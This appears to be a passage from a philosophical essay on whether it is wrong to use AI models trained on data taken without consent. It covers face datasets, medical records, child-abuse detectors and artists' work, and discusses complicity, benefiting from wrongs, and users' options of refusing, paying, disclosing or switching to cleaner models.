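- *FunFace* (2026) notes that MS-Celeb-1M has been withdrawn, and says it uses derived data only to allow a fair comparison with earlier work.
- *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses another version to test methods of hiding people's identities, and acknowledges that the people in it never gave individual consent.

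*FunFace*'s reason could keep a withdrawn dataset in use indefinitely, because each new paper that uses it gives the next one another result to compare with. The comparisons may also be unsound, because a model looks better than it is when tested on faces it has already seen. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) looked for people who appear in both MS1MV3 and WebFace42M, a popular training set, and flagged nearly nine in ten of the people in MS1MV3. It also found that overlap between training and test faces can inflate accuracy tenfold at the strict settings where false matches are supposed to be rare.

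Clean alternatives are improving. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, reviewed 25 datasets of computer-generated faces. A model trained on the best dataset recognised people with 95.67% accuracy, compared with 94.70% for a model trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photographs. CASIA-WebFace is a modest standard, since it has half a million pictures while MS-Celeb-1M has ten million. The generators may also have learned from real faces collected without consent, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues want future generators to use only pictures obtained with consent, or no real pictures.

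### The medical answer

Even if the thousand stolen works include the only good textbook on a rare disease, and the model's answer depends on it, the comparison with Dachau still fails in an important respect. Rascher's crime produced the measurements, whereas the developer copied honest research by the textbook's authors. A doctor can get the same knowledge by buying the book. The patient doesn't need to refuse the answer, but the developer can't claim that it had no alternative, and it owes the authors at least the price of a licence.

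The conditions apply more naturally to a model trained on medical records taken without patients' consent. Suppose the model identifies a dangerous interaction between two drugs that no published study has reported. Doctors could check the warning against records from hospitals whose patients had agreed to research. If those records confirmed the warning, withholding it could kill people, including some of the patients whose records the developer took. Doctors should therefore use the warning and disclose how the developer found it. Patients' representatives should have a say in what happens to the model, and the developer shouldn't profit, because other companies could easily do the same. These are mostly demands on the developer, and none of them is a reason for a patient to ignore the warning.

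Validity may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports on medical prediction models trained on data whose origin nobody could establish. One paper made clinical recommendations even though its authors admitted they didn't know where the data came from. Even a doctor who cares only about accuracy has good reason to ask about a dataset's history in such cases.

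A language model can also pass on findings from abusive research without anybody noticing. If someone asks how to warm a freezing hiker, the answer may draw on papers whose concerns about heart rhythms came from the Dachau hypothermia experiments. Ordinary answers don't cite sources, so the person asking can't know this, and the model's developer probably doesn't either. The sensible response is to make sure the advice agrees with current evidence. Tracing every sentence to its source would be impossible and would do very little for the victims.

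### Training a detector on abuse images

Software that finds child sexual abuse material is a harder test, because its developers may deliberately use records of terrible crimes. The most common method, hash matching, turns each known recording into a short digital fingerprint and looks for files with a similar one. It can't recognise new recordings, so to find those, developers train a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse. The most direct way to train one is with recordings of real abuse.

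Developers have a partial alternative. They can train one model to estimate age and another to recognise pornography, using lawful pictures for both, and flag any image that looks like pornography with a child in it. In Australia, Monash University and the federal police have asked adults to donate childhood photographs of themselves, with full consent, for this kind of research. But ordinary childhood photographs don't look much like abuse, so a detector trained on them may miss things. Even a detector trained only on lawful pictures needs testing on real recordings of abuse before anyone relies on it. False alarms are also a problem. In 2021 Google's system flagged a father who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor, and the company closed his account even though the police cleared him.

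The children in the recordings are often unidentified or still too young to consent to their use in training. Some adult survivors, including a group called the Phoenix 11, have pressed technology companies to find and remove such recordings. This suggests that many would welcome better detection, but it isn't consent to training on their own abuse, and a survivor could reasonably object to the recordings being copied and used again. Developers can reduce the harm by training on computers that the police or a child protection organisation already control, without making new copies or letting staff view the recordings.

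A detector trained on seized recordings is much less likely to encourage further abuse. Abusers earn nothing from files that police have seized, and a good detector makes it harder to trade in new ones. Under the test drawn from *Ferber*, the detector rewards nobody and may shorten how long the recordings circulate. However, someone who obtained its weights could use its scores to steer an image generator towards images of abuse. Its developers therefore have good reason to keep the weights private, and also to disclose that they trained it on real recordings.

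On a strict inheritance view, the detector is as tainted as a model trained on the same recordings to generate more abuse. A defender of that view can answer that the detector does enough good to outweigh its taint. This is reasonable, but it makes taint one consideration among several. A survivor who doesn't want her pictures used could probably explain her objection without mentioning taint, by saying that the pictures are of her and nobody asked her.

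## Complicity and benefiting from another's wrong

A survivor who objects to a detector trained on pictures of her abuse is objecting to what its developers did. The police officer who later runs the detector did not copy any training data, and neither did a patient who asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact. If either of them does wrong, it must be through a connection to someone else's act. One such connection is complicity, which is responsibility for another's wrong that comes from contributing to it, encouraging it or joining in it. Another is wrongful benefit, which is an advantage someone receives from a wrong they did not commit.

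DataEthics.eu's *We Are All Complicit In Digital Theft of Copyright* makes the accusation against everyone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini or similar services, while admitting that it is in many ways unfair to blame them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Acquiring the training data was a wrong.
2. The user knows this, or should know it.
3. By using the output, the user contributes to that wrong or takes a benefit from it.
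4. Knowingly doing either of these without an adequate reason is wrong.
5. So a user who has no adequate reason acts wrongly.

The conclusion is about a person's conduct and doesn't imply any defect in the output, so someone who holds the separation view could accept it. Similarly, a person can refuse to buy a stolen bicycle without thinking it rides badly.

### Whether training on artists' work is theft

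Most people readily accept premise 1 when the data came from a pirate library, but it is harder to defend when artists posted the pictures on the open web themselves. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) tries to work out what protesting artists mean when they call image generators theft. They can't mean that someone literally took their pictures away, since nobody removed any. Plagiarism doesn't cover enough cases either, because near copies are uncommon and not every user imitates a living artist. Goetze concludes that the complaint is mainly about stolen labour. One artist compares developers to people whose robots fly into a farmer's field, harvest the wheat and deliver it to bakers.

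Goetze supports this with John Locke's theory of property. Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore their labour, and that when they mix this labour with materials anyone may use, they own what they make. An artist's free materials include language, ideas, old stories and works in the public domain, so the picture belongs to the artist. A developer who takes the picture to build a model is like a thief who bakes a cake with stolen grain, because both mix their labour with materials they had no right to use.

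The list of free materials also limits the argument. If nobody owns the rules of perspective or the way a horse's leg bends, an artist can't complain that a model learned them from her picture, and much of what a model retains is like this. So the argument gives stronger support to the claim that developers wronged artists by copying their pictures than to the claim that artists own part of whatever the model later generates. But premise 1 requires only that the copying was wrong, and Goetze is mostly concerned with training.

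A common reply to the charge that AI training is theft is that art students also learn from other artists' work, so they would be thieves too. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard 2026) discusses two answers by the philosopher James McIntyre. The first is that a right to freedom of thought protects human learners, whereas a model has no such right. This helps only if creators have very extensive property rights to begin with, which McIntyre doubts. The second compares a website to a gallery that admits visitors but forbids cameras. A website's owner may likewise let people browse but keep out programs that collect training data. Bozenhard objects that most artists don't own the sites where they show their work and have little influence over the companies that do.

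Bozenhard suggests instead that people are responsible for how they use other people's work. Readers can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer, or ask a plagiarist for an explanation, but they can't hold a model responsible in this way. The difference is real, but it doesn't obviously explain why training wrongs anyone. A four-year-old who learns to draw cats from a picture book can't be held responsible in this way either, and nobody thinks the child has stolen anything. A model's developers can also explain what they trained it on.

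Goetze's answer is better because it depends on what artists agreed to, not on how models learn. Artists who post pictures know that other artists will study them, and generally welcome it. They had no such understanding with companies that copied billions of pictures to build a commercial product, so the companies should have asked permission.

This also helps answer the reply that posting a picture publicly implies permission. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) defends a version of that reply for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. He argues that anyone who can lawfully access information may "read it, analyze it, and build on it". But people often share things for one purpose and not another. Someone who posts holiday photographs for friends hasn't agreed to let advertisers study them. According to Bozenhard, Meta has trained on public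 Instagram and Facebook posts dating back to 2007, when hardly anyone could have foreseen this use.

*Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent novels have a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but it is hard to infer permission from an author who has refused it in print. An artist who posts a picture today and says nothing probably expects some company to train on it, but that doesn't mean the artist permits it. Similarly, people in a city with many bicycle thieves may expect their bicycles to be stolen, but they can still complain when it happens.

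Others reply that copying deprives nobody of the original. Goetze answers that theft is wrong because it involves using what belongs to someone without their consent, and compares training to secretly copying a person's notes. That stretches the word "theft", but premise 1 requires only a wrong, and secretly copying someone's notes seems wrong.

Goetze also argues that image generators make badly paid artists worse off while large companies profit, and that this would be unjust even if developers paid royalties. If so, the injustice doesn't come from how developers acquired the data, since the same artists could lose the same commissions to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures.

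### Opinions about training and about outputs

Survey results suggest that many people accept something like premise 1. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) reported that 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners (researchers and industry professionals who work on AI) opposed training on copyrighted work without explicit consent, while 4% of the public and 31% of practitioners were in favour.

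The question asked whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without "explicit informed consent". It didn't mention copyright. Loakman and Lin surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners in 2025, recruiting them through university mailing lists, Reddit, industry contacts and a site where people exchange survey answers. Most respondents lived in Europe. A representative sample might give rather different percentages.

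The question was also about training, so the answers don't show what people think of outputs. More than half of the public respondents used chatbots in their free time, and 90% opposed training without consent, so at least two in five both used chatbots and opposed such training. Some of them may think they are doing wrong by using a chatbot, while others may think only the developer did wrong. The survey doesn't show how many hold each view.

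A survey of about 250 artists in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) comes closer to asking about outputs. While 81% wanted developers to disclose their training data, the artists were more divided on whether AI artwork in their style should be their property, with about 44% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. But an artist could claim ownership of every imitation of her style, including one by a lawfully trained model, so the answers about property don't show that the artists think wrongful training taints a model's outputs.

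Experiments on outputs usually vary who people think made the work. Loakman and Lin cite research in which people rated content lower when they thought AI had made it, regardless of what it was actually like. *Beauty Is Human: When People Love AI-Generated Art, They Think a Human Made It* (2026) also concerns the supposed maker. A viewer who rates an AI picture lower may be thinking of stolen training data, but may equally think that the picture took no effort or that nobody meant anything by it. A better test would show everyone the same AI picture and tell half of them that the developer had paid the artists and half that it hadn't. Such experiments seem to be rare, if any exist.

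### Contributing to something already done

A developer's wrongdoing does not automatically make the user complicit. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that an accomplice's act must at least potentially contribute causally to the wrong, and that the accomplice must know this or be in a position to know it. On their account, how much blame accomplices deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they acted, how much they contributed, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They distinguish complicity from condoning a wrong or associating with wrongdoers, neither of which has to contribute to the wrong.

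The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that complicity doesn't require a causal contribution. In *Complicity* (2000) he considers wrongs that so many people commit together that no single participant is necessary. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where the city would still have been destroyed if any one bomber had stayed at home. Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*).

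A patient who asks a model about two drugs today can't contribute causally to a download that finished years ago. *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017) gives an example that helps show why. A woman with a grudge against a bank sees a robbery in progress and distracts an approaching police car, so the robbers get away. She is an accomplice, although the robbers never learn of her help. If she had walked past the next morning, she couldn't have helped with the robbery. The law can punish people who assist a criminal afterwards, but it generally doesn't treat them as if they had committed the crime.

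Kutz's principle doesn't apply to the patient either, because someone who asks a question isn't taking part in the download. It applies much better to people who work for the developer. Kutz discusses an engineer whose control modules go into consumer products and who has reason to believe they also go into land mines. He thinks the engineer can't escape accountability by pointing to the consumer products. An employee who removes duplicates from a collection of books known to be pirated is in a similar position.

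Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too heavily on what people can sincerely believe about their own role, since some are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether the employee's description of the job makes sense given the organisation's aims and rules. "I only remove duplicates" doesn't make sense as a description if the purpose of removing them is to prepare stolen books for training.

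Bazargan-Forward offers another basis for complicity, which is authorising someone to act on one's behalf. That would cover a developer that hires a contractor to gather a million pictures and tells it not to ask where they came from. It wouldn't normally cover the developer's customers, because they asked only for an answer or a picture.

It is also uncertain whether most users meet the knowledge requirement in premise 2. Views in American law differ on whether an accomplice must want the crime to succeed or need only know that they are helping. Hardly any users want developers to steal, and most would be just as happy with a licensed model. Many know generally that developers have trained on work without permission. But as DataEthics.eu complains, companies won't say exactly what they trained on, so a user often can't find out whether a particular model was built with stolen work. A hospital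 about to sign a large contract can demand an answer, and is more at fault if it doesn't ask.

### Customers and the next model

A thief may steal a painting only because a dealer has promised to buy it. The dealer's promise then contributes to the theft, even though the payment comes afterward. AI developers have no such agreement with individual subscribers, but they spend money on training because they expect people to pay for the result. Someone who subscribes today can't have caused a wrong already committed in training, but may add to the expectation of revenue that makes the next one worthwhile. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about demand when it upheld Ohio's ban on possessing child abuse pictures.

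A user becomes complicit by funding future wrongdoing only if the developer is likely to take data wrongfully again and customers' money makes that more likely. Either condition can fail. A developer that has begun buying or licensing books may spend new subscription revenue on those. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may pay the developer nothing, though free use can still make the model more popular and help the developer attract investors.

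Many people will answer that one customer makes no difference. Levine points out in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that each member of a large group can often say this truthfully, even when the group does enormous harm. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) applies the point to universities that let students use generative AI. Developers build general-purpose models for everybody, and would keep building them if one university withdrew. He mainly discusses energy use, badly paid labour and privacy, but says similar reasoning applies to scraped data.

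The usual reply is about expected effects. Suppose that a developer will take another 1,000 works without permission for every million subscribers it gains. Almost every new subscriber changes nothing, but the one who completes a million triggers 1,000 thefts. A person who has no idea how close the total is has a one-in-a-million chance of being that subscriber, so the expected effect of subscribing is:

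1/1,000,000 × 1,000 works = 0.001 of a work

At the roughly $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay authors, that comes to $3. Someone who would happily pay $3 to put things right can't say the amount is too small to think about.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects to such calculations because real companies don't respond so precisely to changes in sales. A developer's decision to use pirated books probably depends much more on its rivals, lawyers and investors than on whether it has 40 million customers or 41 million. The chance that one subscriber changes the decision could therefore be far below one in a million. Likewise, de Fine Licht thinks a single university's effect on climate change is "effectively zero", even when he counts small changes in the probability of harm.

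That conclusion is a little hasty, because if customers together cause some theft, the average customer's share of it can't be zero. Some customers can matter less than average only if others matter more. The objection therefore works only if customers have little influence, even collectively, on how developers get their data. This is plausible for a developer that would use pirated books whatever its size, but not for one that would license them if enough customers insisted. Buyers can also act together, and de Fine Licht thinks universities are well placed to do so, because AI companies want them as clients and recruit their graduates.

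Someone might still object to taking part even if it changes nothing. De Fine Licht replies that a university that avoided every supplier with a bad history would have to give up its computers, because mining companies extract many of their materials under terrible conditions. That is a good argument against a complete ban, but it doesn't show that taking part is innocent. A supplier's bad history can count against a purchase without ruling it out, and people can avoid some suppliers without avoiding them all.

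### Benefiting without contributing

A person can gain from a wrong without contributing to it. In 2007 the philosopher Daniel Butt argued that even innocent beneficiaries can owe the victims something. He reasoned that someone who condemns a wrong should want its effects put right, and can't consistently keep the gain while the victim goes uncompensated. Butt thinks this can apply even to people who never asked for the benefit, although they needn't give up more than they gained.

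Robert Goodin and Christian Barry considered the same problem in 2014, focusing more on cases where the holder can't simply return the benefit, as they could an object. In a 2013 article, Goodin had argued that people should give up what they gained from historical wrongs even if nobody can identify the right person to receive it, in which case the money could go to a public purpose. This suits AI well because a scraped dataset may contain the work of millions of people, and a user can't send each of them a fraction of a cent. The money could go to a fund for artists instead.

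Also in 2014, Avia Pasternak argued that people who knowingly accept an advantage they could easily have turned down owe more than people who had no choice. Someone who types a living artist's name into an image generator chooses the benefit in a way that someone whose bank quietly starts using a language model to answer letters does not. According to Goetze, users of Stable Diffusion found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, improved their pictures. Stability AI disabled this for his work only after he complained publicly.

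The main objection is that benefiting from a wrong does not by itself create a duty. Suppose a thief steals your neighbour's loud motorcycle and you start sleeping better. You have gained from a crime, but few people would say that you owe her the value of your better sleep. If the thief also steals her wallet and drops it in your garden, you have to return it because it is hers, just as you would if the wind had blown it there. In 2015, Robert Huseby entirely rejected the principle that beneficiaries should pay.

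The motorcycle example seems to me to show that Butt's principle is too broad as it stands, though perhaps not that it is wrong. The principle is more persuasive when the beneficiary's gain is the victim's loss, as when someone hangs the near copy of a stolen picture on a wall instead of buying a print from the artist. The medical answer is more like the good night's sleep, because the patient's gain takes nothing from the artists whose pictures the developer stole.

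The size of the benefit also depends on what would have happened without the wrong. Suppose a company used to pay illustrators $200,000 a year and now pays $10,000 for an image model trained on their pictures without permission, saving $190,000. If it could have bought the same results from a fully licensed model for $30,000, it would have dropped the illustrators anyway, and the wrong saved it only $20,000. On Butt's view it would owe at most that much. But if no licensed model could have done the work, the company would have kept paying the illustrators, and the wrong saved it the whole $190,000.

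### Using the results of an evil act

Catholic moral theologians have long judged how far a person may cooperate in someone else's wrong. They distinguish formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, in which the helper assists without sharing it. Material cooperation can be acceptable if the help is remote enough and the reason for giving it is serious enough.

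In 2000 the legal scholar and theologian Cathleen Kaveny pointed out that this tradition didn't fit people who use the results of a wrong afterwards. She called this the appropriation of evil and described it as the mirror image of cooperation. A cooperator worries that her own act will become part of someone else's wrong, while an appropriator makes the results of someone else's wrong part of her own plans. Kaveny was concerned that the appropriator may gradually come to approve of the wrong or stop noticing it. That is a reasonable worry about AI, since a company that depends on a model has a motive not to ask what its developer did. It applies more to the company's managers than to someone who asks the model one question.

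Some manufacturers produced their COVID-19 vaccines in cell lines grown from fetuses aborted decades earlier, while others used such cells only in tests. The Catholic Church regards abortion as a grave wrong, so Catholics asked whether they could accept the vaccines. In December 2020 the Vatican's office for doctrine said they could when no ethically irreproachable vaccine was available. It reasoned that the person vaccinated had only a remote connection to the abortion, and that the pandemic was a grave danger. It added that using the vaccines did not imply approval of abortion or of using cells from aborted fetuses, and it urged drug companies and governments to provide alternatives.

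The US bishops advised people who had a choice to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, whose makers had used the cells only for testing, rather than AstraZeneca's, which was produced in them. They accepted AstraZeneca's for people who had no choice.

A reader who sees nothing wrong with abortion can still use the structure of this judgment. Acceptability depends on how close the connection to the wrong is, how serious the need is and whether there is a better option, and the manufacturer has a greater responsibility than the patient. However, Kaveny's idea of appropriation describes taking the vaccine more accurately than the Vatican's description of it as a remote form of cooperation in the abortion, because nobody in 2020 could have helped with an abortion that took place decades before.

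People can go on using finished model weights without anyone repeating the original wrong, as they can with the fetal cell lines used to make some vaccines. But developers usually collect more data for each new model. The Vatican would surely have judged vaccines differently if every new one had required a new abortion, and a developer that keeps taking work without permission is closer to that case.

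### Four users

The model trained on a thousand stolen works might have users like these:

| User | Contribution to further wrongs | Benefit that depends on the stolen works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hobbyist who makes pictures for a game with friends | Very small, and smaller still on a free account | Little, unless the pictures imitate one of the artists |
| A company that used to hire the artists | Larger, because it pays more and other firms may copy it | Possibly most of what it saves |
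| A hospital that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations | Moderate, through a large contract | Close to nothing if none of the stolen works was medical |
| An illustrator whose own pictures the developer stole | Very small | Some, though other artists lost work too |

The hobbyist has a weak reason for using the model but also does very little, so it would be hard to blame them for requesting a picture of a dragon on a hill. They would be easier to blame if they requested a dragon in the style of a particular artist who has objected, because they would be seeking to benefit from her work when they could easily have asked for something else.

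The argument applies most clearly to the company. Its managers knew whose pictures the developer had taken, because they used to pay for them, and they now save money at those artists' expense. The need to cut costs would not normally justify taking someone's work without paying. Even so, most of the artists' loss may come from automation rather than the theft. If a licensed model would have replaced them too, complicity in the theft is only part of what went wrong, though the company may still owe its illustrators decent treatment as former suppliers.

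The hospital has the best reason to keep using the model. If the model prevents a fatal combination of drugs, few people would want doctors to stop using it because of a thousand stolen pictures. Lepora and Goodin make a similar point about aid workers, who may have to work with armed groups to reach people who need help. They think such workers can be complicit and still be right to continue. The hospital's reason applies to uses that protect patients, but not to others, such as illustrating its newsletter. As a large customer, the hospital can also ask the developer about its data, which a patient can't.

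An illustrator whose pictures helped train a model may still wrong other people by using it. She can forgive the developer on her own behalf but not on theirs, and 999 of a thousand training works might belong to them. She also doesn't give up her own complaint by using the model, just as a man whose land the government seized for a road may drive on that road and still demand compensation. She may even have a better claim than other users to some benefit from the model, since nobody paid her for her part in it.

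### Refusing, paying, disclosing or switching

A user who is troubled by the argument can stop using the model. Refusal ends the user's benefit and any contribution to the next theft, but gives the artists nothing. It can also harm other people. De Fine Licht reports that more than 27% of leading American research universities discourage the use of generative AI or restrict it heavily. He argues that under a ban students will use it in secret, and that those with little money or time are most likely to. Refusal probably works best for large buyers who say publicly what would bring them back.

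Payment addresses the complaint more directly, at least if the complaint is about money. Legal scholars have proposed levies on AI companies or compulsory licences, and *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright holders that would cover AI training on their work. Users don't have to wait for any of these, and the company in the example could spend its $20,000 on new commissions from the same illustrators. But in the artists' survey, 22% said they would go without payment as long as nobody used the work for profit, and another 20% would donate it freely. This suggests that a fee is not the main concern for many artists, and paying people who would have refused doesn't give them back the choice. Kyi and colleagues suggest that representative bodies, similar to the works councils in some European countries, could give or refuse consent for a whole group.

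Disclosure is the easiest response. A company that labels its pictures as AI-generated lets customers decide, and may prevent some of the self-deception that Kaveny worried about. But disclosure doesn't repay anyone, and crediting the artists can even harm them, as Kyi and colleagues point out, because people may associate them with pictures the artists would hate. Disclosure by the developer is more useful, since users can't choose sensibly between models without knowing what they were trained on.

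Switching to a cleaner model ends the connection with the wrong and rewards a developer that behaved better. A fan artist quoted in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, considered a model trained on a "consensual dataset" more ethical than one trained on stolen data. The artist compared the difference to that between starting from an outline its maker had offered to everyone and tracing someone's drawing. Another artist in the study agreed that consent would help, but still worried that people would use the model to make pictures "derogatory to other people", which clean data would not prevent.

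Users who want to switch also have to check what "clean" means. Loakman and Lin cite Olmo, a family of language models trained on a published dataset called Dolma, as an example of ethical data collection. Anyone can see what is in Dolma, which is more than most developers allow. But most of it is text from ordinary web pages, whose writers didn't agree to its use in training. The models trained only on openly licensed text come closer to real consent, though they are much less capable than the leading commercial ones. That difference may not matter for the hobbyist's dragon. A hospital would have to test whether a cleaner model misses dangerous prescriptions more often. If it does, the hospital has a good reason to keep its current model while pressing the developer to pay the artists.
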